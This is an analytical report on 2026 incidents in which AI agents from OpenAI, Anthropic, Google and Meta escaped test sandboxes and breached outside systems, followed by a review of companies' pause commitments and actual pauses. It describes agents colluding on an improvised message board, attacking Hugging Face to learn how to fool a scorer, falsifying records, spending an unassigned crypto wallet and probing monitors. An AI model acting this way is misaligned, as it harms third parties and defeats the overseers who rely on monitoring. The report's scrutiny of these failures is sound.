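OpenAI had described its monitoring of internal coding agents as almost complete. According to AiNews, the company used a model to review tens of millions of their work sessions and flag misbehaviour within 30 minutes, and this monitoring covered more than 99.9% of their activity. OpenAI had found agents getting around restrictions, but no sabotage or scheming in real use. In May 2026, OpenAI also wrote in its framework for regulators that it estimated the probability and severity of harm from loss of control.

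The 0.1% figure did not cover agents in training runs and evaluations, where the incidents began. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the dates. On 8 May, an agent in a training run needed files from the internet, which it could not reach, and tried to break into an internal software service to get them. Within a week, agents that were supposed to work separately were using that service as an improvised message board. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access.

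In late June, agents took administrator control of the same service during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. A security alert on 27 June led responders to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Heavy agent activity crashed the service on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered the administrator-level break-in and took the service offline. They fixed the weaknesses they had found, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

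OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant. Their own responders had found the board eight days before the service went offline. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". That summary is fair. The decision of 27 June was the more serious error because staff already knew the agents were misusing the service.

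### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI started new ExploitGym runs with tens of thousands of agents. Some used GPT-5.6 Sol, and others used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. To measure the models' full ability, the company had switched off the safeguards it includes in its customer products. It relied on sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to be cut off from the internet and from each other. Agents escaped their sandboxes again and built a new message board.

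Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated what happened next. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, and these agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

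Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

On 10 July, an agent found working login details for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet and posted them for the other agents. On 11 July, agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its customers. They ran their own code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. In under 13 hours, they went from initial access to one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and recovered records of 17,613 separate actions, according to Dubach.

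Wijk and colleagues found from the transcripts that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the other agents. This contradicts Fortune's (2026) suggestion in late July that the models might not have considered their work cheating. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase quickly took part in the attack.

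OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking online for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Their explanation is more worrying, because a general method of fooling the scorer could make a company misjudge every model it tests that way, while a stolen answer spoils the result of only one task.

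The two accounts also differ on whether agents managed to falsify their records. The outside investigators found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. These findings may concern different logs, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. According to both accounts, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer and showed little or no sign of trying to deceive people.

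### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, agents took administrator control of a computing cluster in OpenAI's research environment. Some of them used another unreleased model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra but with different later training, and this set off an alert. While investigating it, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that an attacker had taken some of those same details. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the likely connection on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

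Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent". In September, Altman called the attack terrifying. By then OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack.

Fortune (2026) asked OpenAI whether the models involved had reached the Critical level of cyber capability in its safety framework. One expert told the magazine that, on a plain reading of the framework, they had. OpenAI did not answer, but in September it named Astra its first Critical model, which implied that the July models had not reached that level. The expert had a strong case, because OpenAI's own report concludes that the agents found previously unknown flaws and successfully attacked "hardened production environments". OpenAI could reply that hundreds of agents did this together, while its threshold concerns what one model can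 do, but a customer or a thief could also run hundreds of copies of a model.

The outside investigation is good evidence of how the agents behaved but weak evidence of how OpenAI behaved. The investigators worked on site for a total of six days, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. The May incidents, the attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's response were outside the investigation's scope, so the only detailed account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI.

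METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents and whether developers' planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR accepts a full investigation could take weeks or months. One of the July investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one.

### The Medicare portal

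Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. In an internal evaluation on 18 June, the agent had to research public spending on medicine. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent got around the refusal. It read public and non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

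OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while reviewing past agent activity after the July attack, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). Altman did not mention the breach when he met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). He may not have known about it. On 5 September, OpenAI said publicly that it was still notifying parties its models had affected "in less significant ways".

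The notification came on 10 September, in an email to an inbox that Services Australia, the agency running the portal, keeps for security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the next nine days from documents that the government released on 23 November. Staff saw the email after almost 36 hours, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September. The government also lost some time, but OpenAI had known for a month about a flaw that the agency could have fixed.

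Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in New York on 23 September and called it "obviously unacceptable", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Marles described the damage as "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). A task force began examining how the government had missed the intrusion and whether OpenAI had broken the law.

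OpenAI said it spent the delay "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. But on 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information. He confirmed that agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites. He also agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

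### The wiki and the disclosure page

In another case, outsiders discovered what OpenAI's agents were doing before the company disclosed it. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. People had edited the wiki only about 20 times in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the next day that the agents were its own. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

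In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI replied that it had considered the episode similar to cases of misalignment it had already shared. It had published earlier examples of agents using the internet in unintended ways. In July it had also described a misaligned internal model that it took offline while it built new safeguards, in a post that thezvi praised as very candid. But a website's owner cannot learn what happened on their site from an earlier post about similar behaviour.

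On 16 September OpenAI published voluntary rules, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six incident reports. A month later its disclosure page listed 19 incidents, summarised in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them.

In one June case, which OpenAI rated critical, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. An automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct, so training on those grades could have made the behaviour more likely. In another case, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI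 discovered this in September, more than two months later.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Until August, Anthropic rated the risk from its models' misalignment very low. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic found the breaches only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check its old transcripts.

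Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* attributes the breaches to a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment that let the models reach the internet. It also reports that an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false anonymous tip about a homicide in July. Such a tip can do harm even if no computer system fails, since officers may spend time on it or suspect an innocent person. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry in October that it had found no incidents involving that country's government websites.

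Google and Meta reported cases from tests run by Irregular, a company that evaluates the security of AI models. On 18 September, Google admitted that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies without permission during a safety test in May, at least 110 days earlier. Hassabis's October remark about early warning shots therefore applied to his own company too. Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into company systems, apparently Meta's own, during an evaluation. Both companies' safety frameworks cover misaligned models, but neither case became public until after OpenAI and Anthropic had reported theirs.

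On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs a mathematics test. Trajectory Labs, a research company, had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to stop. They sought administrators' login details and confidential test records, and some posed as Epoch employees. After the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents returned to the real one, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026). Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch could not confirm. Google did not run the experiment, so the case is evidence of how the model behaves under extreme instructions, not of how Google tests it.

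The table shows how many days passed before the developer learned of each event, and how many more passed before it told anyone affected or the public found out. A blank cell means that no date is public.

| Incident | Event | Discovery by the developer | Disclosure | Days from event to discovery | Days from discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July to Hugging Face, 21 July to the public | 9 | 0 to Hugging Face, 1 to the public |
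| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September to the agency, 23 September to the public | 54 | 30 to the agency, 43 to the public |
| OpenAI: cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | Mid-October | 67 to 96 | About 2 to 6 weeks |
| OpenAI: DSEwiki | | | 4 September, by outside researchers | | |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 23 July or later | 30 July | 84 to 120 for the earliest | 7 at most |
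| Google: three companies | May | | 18 September | | |
| Meta: Muse Spark 1.1 | | | | | |
| Trajectory Labs: Epoch AI | 20 October | | By 16 November | | |

### Three different failures

People who say that a company lost control of an AI agent may mean that the model exceeded its instructions, that its test environment was not sealed, or that nobody at the company noticed. All three happened at OpenAI in July. Either a model that followed its instructions or a properly sealed test environment would have been enough to prevent the harm.

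Before the summer, OpenAI said it had seen sabotage only in artificial tests. Because of the models' behaviour, it can no longer say that. The behaviour does not contradict what Altman and Amodei said about superintelligence.

The sandbox escape is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of its tests. Even its August report has the heading "Cybersecurity evaluations like ExploitGym were conducted in a secure environment". OpenAI had designed the environment to be secure, but agents reached the internet from it in May and July. The breaches at Anthropic and Google likewise show that nobody had properly checked whether the models were cut off from the outside world.

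The failure to notice undermines the figures on monitoring. OpenAI's claim that less than 0.1% of agent activity went unmonitored may have been true of coding agents, but readers could easily have taken it to cover all internal use. In October, the company said it had extended its misalignment monitoring to all traffic from evaluations and reinforcement learning (a form of training by reward), which implies that the earlier system had not covered all of it.

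Not noticing was the most dangerous of the three, because a company can use an off switch only if it knows something is wrong. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's staff shut down the message board and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, though they could probably have done much of this in June.

Stuart Russell said in November that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its computing infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI confirms that agents gained administrator control of a research cluster but does not say how large it was. The incident fits a United Nations scientific panel's definition of loss of control, a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system, because OpenAI failed to constrain its agents. It does not fit the International AI Safety Report's stricter definition, because OpenAI regained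 control within days.

### The companies' explanations

Misconfiguration is a better excuse for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Claude models reached the internet through an error in a test environment, and Mythos 5, which mistook that environment for a simulation, was at least attempting the kind of task it had been given. OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox and attacked a company they knew was outside their task. But misconfiguration only explains how Mythos 5 could do damage, not why it went ahead after considering that its target might be real.

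OpenAI also points out that its models were running under test conditions, without the safeguards that customers get. In preliminary experiments after the attack, its normal product setup made models more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. If that reduction had applied evenly in July, about seven agents would have joined the attack instead of 700, and so few might never have found each other. This is a good reason to think the public versions are safer. But the agents in the test attacked Hugging Face's real systems, and developers will keep running such tests because they need to know what a model can do, so the least restricted copies of the most capable models will be inside the companies.

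The product safeguards do not prevent every failure either. In July, several developers reported that the released GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and whole databases without permission, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). That page is a machine-written summary of news coverage, so it is weak evidence about any one case. Still, the complaints came from customers using the product, so the explanation about test conditions does not apply to them.

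OpenAI presents its disclosures as voluntary, which is only partly convincing. Hugging Face announced the July attack, outside researchers exposed the wiki posts, and the Australian government announced the Medicare breach. In each case OpenAI either spoke afterwards or left the announcement to others. It deserves more credit for the incidents on its disclosure page that no outsider had reported, such as the cryptocurrency payment.

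Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, while the page listed only 19 incidents in mid-October. One incident can affect many organisations, so the difference does not necessarily mean that OpenAI is hiding incidents. The company is also searching thoroughly, spending more than $500,000 a day.

OpenAI has also become faster at disclosing incidents. On 6 October, a model that grades other models tried to upload fraudulent reports, and OpenAI added the incident to the page within ten days. On 18 November, the company disclosed that a few weeks earlier an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient.

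## Promises to pause, and the pauses that took place

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. But by the end of August, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their training. Since 2023, written promises to pause have become weaker, while actual pauses have become more common. In nearly every case, the company itself decided when to resume.

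### What Anthropic promised in 2023 and 2026

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safety measures. The levels were loosely based on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build a more capable model but could not meet the safety measures for that model's level. It defined scaling as any broad increase in capability, so the promise covered training as well as release.

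In a footnote, Anthropic said it would judge a model's danger against a baseline that excluded other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". If a competitor had already released a catastrophically dangerous model, an equally dangerous Claude would still have counted as catastrophic.

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy that the company was adopting unilaterally. The statement also welcomed the British government's interest in such policies. In May 2025, Anthropic still summarised the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

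Version 3.0 replaced this in February 2026. Anthropic's main argument was that careless developers would set the pace if a careful one stopped. The argument depends on measuring the risk to society from all developers together, which Anthropic now wrote is the risk that matters. By that measure, a dangerous Claude adds less to the total if rivals already sell something as dangerous. The 2023 footnote had ruled out this reasoning. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

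The new policy has an appendix of "competitor-contingent" commitments, under which Anthropic would follow its own recommendations for the industry if it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing the same. The July 2026 version still included this appendix. The policy also has a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

A member of Anthropic's staff who had pushed for the change defended it in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The writer argued that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the writer conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. A critic replied in the comments on LessWrong, a forum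 for discussing AI risk, that if the promise had been conditional all along, the company could have said so in the policy. The critic considered the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one a massive change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

The critic is right about the text. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it expected its main commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints", and few readers would take that to mean constraints that applied only until competition became intense. The defence does show that Anthropic amended a promise it had reserved the right to amend, which is better than secretly ignoring it. But the difference is small for anyone relying on the promise, because the company withdrew it before keeping it had required much sacrifice.

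### The clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or eliminated commitments to pause at danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, so its critical wording is unsurprising, but the companies' older documents do contain firmer terms.

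OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, ruled out further development of any model whose risk remained Critical after safeguards. The 2025 version still includes a halt, but OpenAI can end it by specifying safeguards that meet a standard OpenAI sets.

Google DeepMind had promised less, saying in its 2024 framework only that it might put development or deployment on hold if it could not make a model safe. Meta's 2025 framework, by contrast, committed the company to stop developing a model that reached its critical risk threshold.

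| Company | Earlier term | Later term | Role of rivals in the later term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training or delay release if the safeguards for a model's level are not ready | 2026: publish goals and risk reports; no general promise to pause | Stricter commitments apply if other developers make them too |
| OpenAI | 2023: no further development of a model whose risk stays Critical after safeguards | 2025: halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards, but must stay more protective than the rival |
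| Google DeepMind | 2024: a hold on development or release is one possible response | Weakened or eliminated, according to the institute's reviewers | – |
| Meta | 2025: stop development at the critical threshold | Weakened or eliminated, according to the institute's reviewers | – |

Under their clauses about rivals, Anthropic would do more than its modest initial commitment if others joined in, while OpenAI may do less than its stricter one if a rival is careless. OpenAI's arrangement is safer as written because the company has to act, and announce that it is acting, before it lowers its standard. Anthropic doesn't have to do more until it is confident about several competitors at once.

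### What leaders said they would support

While the written commitments were weakening, several leaders said they would welcome a pause if others joined. Hassabis told an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 that he thought he would back one if every other company and country took part. Anthropic's June pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. A July open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them, according to Fortune (2026).

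Amodei borrowed the letter's title for his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September. He wrote that a pause had made little sense to him in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying them to make later systems safe, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thought that current models could teach researchers a great deal, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He asked every developer to act as if the attack had happened to them.

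His plan asks companies to pace development, taking enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it. Pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The plan has three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination among governments worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators. The limits on speed come with the second step, and competition law makes some of that coordination difficult without government support. As of 12 September, Anthropic had not yet promised to slow down.

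Altman called the proposal for evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He welcomed the idea of a federal framework but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before it dealt with safety. This removed an excuse that Amodei's plan had left open, at least for measures a company can take alone. Musk replied "Dario is right" without setting conditions or committing xAI to anything. Zuckerberg disagreed. He implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's delay of its Muse model as proof that companies could handle the problem themselves, ETV Bharat reported. President Trump also objected.

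On 30 November Amodei and Altman both went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and it can be built safely. He added in brackets that if Anthropic ever stopped believing safety was possible, "we would stop". This promise doesn't depend on rivals and is the closest thing to the 2023 commitment that Anthropic has offered since, but it depends entirely on what Anthropic believes. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi found no explanation of why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely or how he would discover that he was wrong. thezvi also asked Amodei to say plainly whether a pause would be desirable if everyone joined. Two of Amodei's three reasons would still apply, so his answer may well be no. If so, he disagrees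 with Hassabis on the main question, not just on tactics.

Altman said OpenAI would prefer never building superintelligence to losing control of the future, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). He cited OpenAI's September pause as an example of the company acting on its concerns.

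### What the companies actually stopped

OpenAI stopped work in stages after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in August that it first paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code, and it complained of "great cost and delays" to its research. It then spent two weeks without reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened and attacked its research environments. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company's largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August, when Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) appeared. OpenAI restarted the run two days later.

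OpenAI's framework did not require this pause, judging by the company's own timetable. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* links the pause both to the attack and to early evidence about Astra's cyber capability. That evidence obliged OpenAI only to add safeguards. The duty to halt would have begun when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, which it did four days after restarting its largest run. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Pachocki, the chief scientist, telling reporters that the company also had to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", so he evidently did not expect rivals to stop.

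Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that in August OpenAI reduced the number of connections through which models might reach the internet, but kept some for measurement, record-keeping and logins. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error, got online and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused again, and this time set teams of AI agents to look for ways out. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had limited internet access.

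OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, resuming reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It now trains its most capable models without internet access and intends to do so until it has adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote that its agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a more difficult route.

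OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after training had resumed. The public had no way of knowing about it during that time, which was twice as long as the pause. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told both organisations it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

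The framework's duty to halt could have applied in September, because Astra had been at the Critical level since the start of the month. An agent's escape from a supposedly sealed environment is good evidence that the safeguards around it fall short of any sensible Critical standard. But the framework bases its halts on a model's capabilities and has no rule that stops training after an escape. OpenAI presented the pause as a response to the incident.

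Anthropic's first interruption got less attention. The company disclosed in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Claude had broken into three organisations during such evaluations. By then Anthropic's policy contained no general promise to pause, so the company made this decision outside the policy.

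Companies also held back finished models. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had kept Mythos from release between February and June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Meta delayed Muse for months over safety and security concerns. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The US government forced other pauses. The Trump administration's export controls made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks in the summer, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Fortune reported in July.

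### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay of November 2026 was different because, Amodei wrote, no incident or credible concern about one had caused it. The company had decided that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment than it had at the time. It therefore postponed the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, "by at least six weeks, from November to January". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei would extend the delay if necessary.

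Some reports exaggerated the pause. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reported that Anthropic had delayed the release of a new model, and Landymore wrote much the same, but the essay describes a delay to the start of training. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, and Tech Trenches complains that "what sells this quarter arrived on schedule". The blog does say that Anthropic was holding some newer models back from general release until it had better filters against misuse.

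Tech Trenches also asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know the delay happened, since only the company has seen the original start date. A LessWrong commenter suggested a more innocent possibility, that Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter thought a whistleblower would soon expose such a public claim if it were false.

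The best evidence is in Anthropic's share prospectus. According to Tech Trenches, the company told investors on 26 October that it had recently delayed pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. A false statement there could have led to lawsuits, and even Tech Trenches accepts that the company rescheduled something. So the delay was probably real, but outsiders can't tell how long it will last. A move from November to January could mean a delay of six to thirteen weeks.

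Anthropic's policy did not require the delay. The 2023 version might have, since under it the company had to stop when its safeguards lagged behind its models. Nine months after dropping that rule, Anthropic unilaterally did much of what the rule would have required. But in 2026 it did not say how secure its weights or how well aligned its models had to be before pretraining could begin, though in 2023 it had published the standard for ending a pause.

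| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Length | Did a framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run | Smaller runs, evaluations, other research, products | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | It required extra safeguards, but not a halt |
| Anthropic, disclosed in August | Outside cyber evaluations; higher-risk training environments | Lower-risk training | Several weeks | No |
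| Meta, by September | Release of Muse | Not stated | Months | Unclear |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Security tests by AI agents | 11 days | Arguably, because Astra was already Critical |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model | Product releases | At least six weeks | No |

### Pausing alone or waiting for everyone

The case against a company pausing alone is that it changes who leads without making AI safer. In the discussion that StanislavKrym started, a commenter who defended Anthropic argued that stopping for good would be a bad bet if, for example, Anthropic saw an 80% chance of things going well with itself developing AI quickly, but only 60% with a rival doing so.

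The same reasoning gives a different answer for short delays. Let *s* be the chance of a good outcome if the careful company leads and does not pause, *s*′ the higher chance if it pauses and keeps its lead, and *r* the chance if a less careful rival takes over. If a pause loses the lead with probability *q*, it is worthwhile when

(1 − *q*) × *s*′ + *q* × *r* > *s*, and so *q* < (*s*′ − *s*) / (*s*′ − *r*).

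With the commenter's figures, and a pause that raises 80% to 85%, the limit on *q* is 20%. A permanent stop fails the test because it would almost certainly lose the lead, but a six-week delay could pass. Amodei wrote that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China, and considerably more of any lead over OpenAI.

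Each company supplies its own guesses for the inputs. A company that overestimates how careful it is will set *r* too low and reject pauses it should accept.

Conditional promises are meant to solve this problem, since nobody loses a lead if everyone stops together. But if each of five companies promises to pause only once the other four have paused, none of them will ever pause. They can pause together if all five agree on a date, provided somebody drafts the agreement and checks that they comply. The leaders' statements of 2026 mostly did not say which kind of promise they meant. A single refusal also releases everybody else, which is why Tech Trenches called Anthropic's June pledge one "that never has to be kept". Zuckerberg gave such a refusal in September.

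Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and plans for advanced AI, rejects both positions. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the US lead over China is far too short to allow this without a deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing. A lone pause may therefore change what the other side does, a possibility the race argument leaves out. Whether China would respond that way is a guess about politics, and a government could test it far better than a company could.

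The pauses of 2026 weaken the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop alone. OpenAI did so twice and Anthropic at least twice. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September pause began, as people who make that claim would predict, but OpenAI suffered no obvious lasting harm. Some of the delays offset each other, since both companies lost weeks within the same half-year. But pauses this short provide little evidence of what would happen to a company that stopped for a year, which is the situation Anthropic described when it dropped its promise.

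These pauses also give critics of voluntary pauses a good argument. In August OpenAI stopped, worked on its defences and judged itself ready to continue, and within a month a model was online again. OpenAI's agents then found holes in almost all the connections the company had chosen to keep. Its engineers were presumably doing their best both times. The August pause ended too early because OpenAI wanted to resume and also decided when it was safe to do so. The same conflict of interest existed in every other pause in the table. Somebody else controlled the decision to restart only when Washington suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

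## Proposed limits on how capable models may become

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would slow developers down before their models became too capable to supervise. A few hours later, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits among themselves. Under either plan, a company could go past a given level of capability only once its safeguards had caught up.

### OpenAI's argument for a limit

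In their essay for OpenAI, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which would rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds before going further. Altman and Brockman want every developer to follow the same standards so that careful companies don't fall behind, and they complain that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing what its rivals do.

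They leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In 2023, they and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly wanted the limits on such systems to be set democratically, according to The Decoder's *openai bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. In the new essay, they still suggest no procedure for this.

The limits would apply even to an AI that does exactly what its developers intend. The argument runs roughly as follows:

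1. A perfectly aligned AI could still be vastly beyond human understanding.
2. People may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding.
3. People must remain in control.
4. Developers should therefore limit how far AI exceeds people, even if alignment succeeds.

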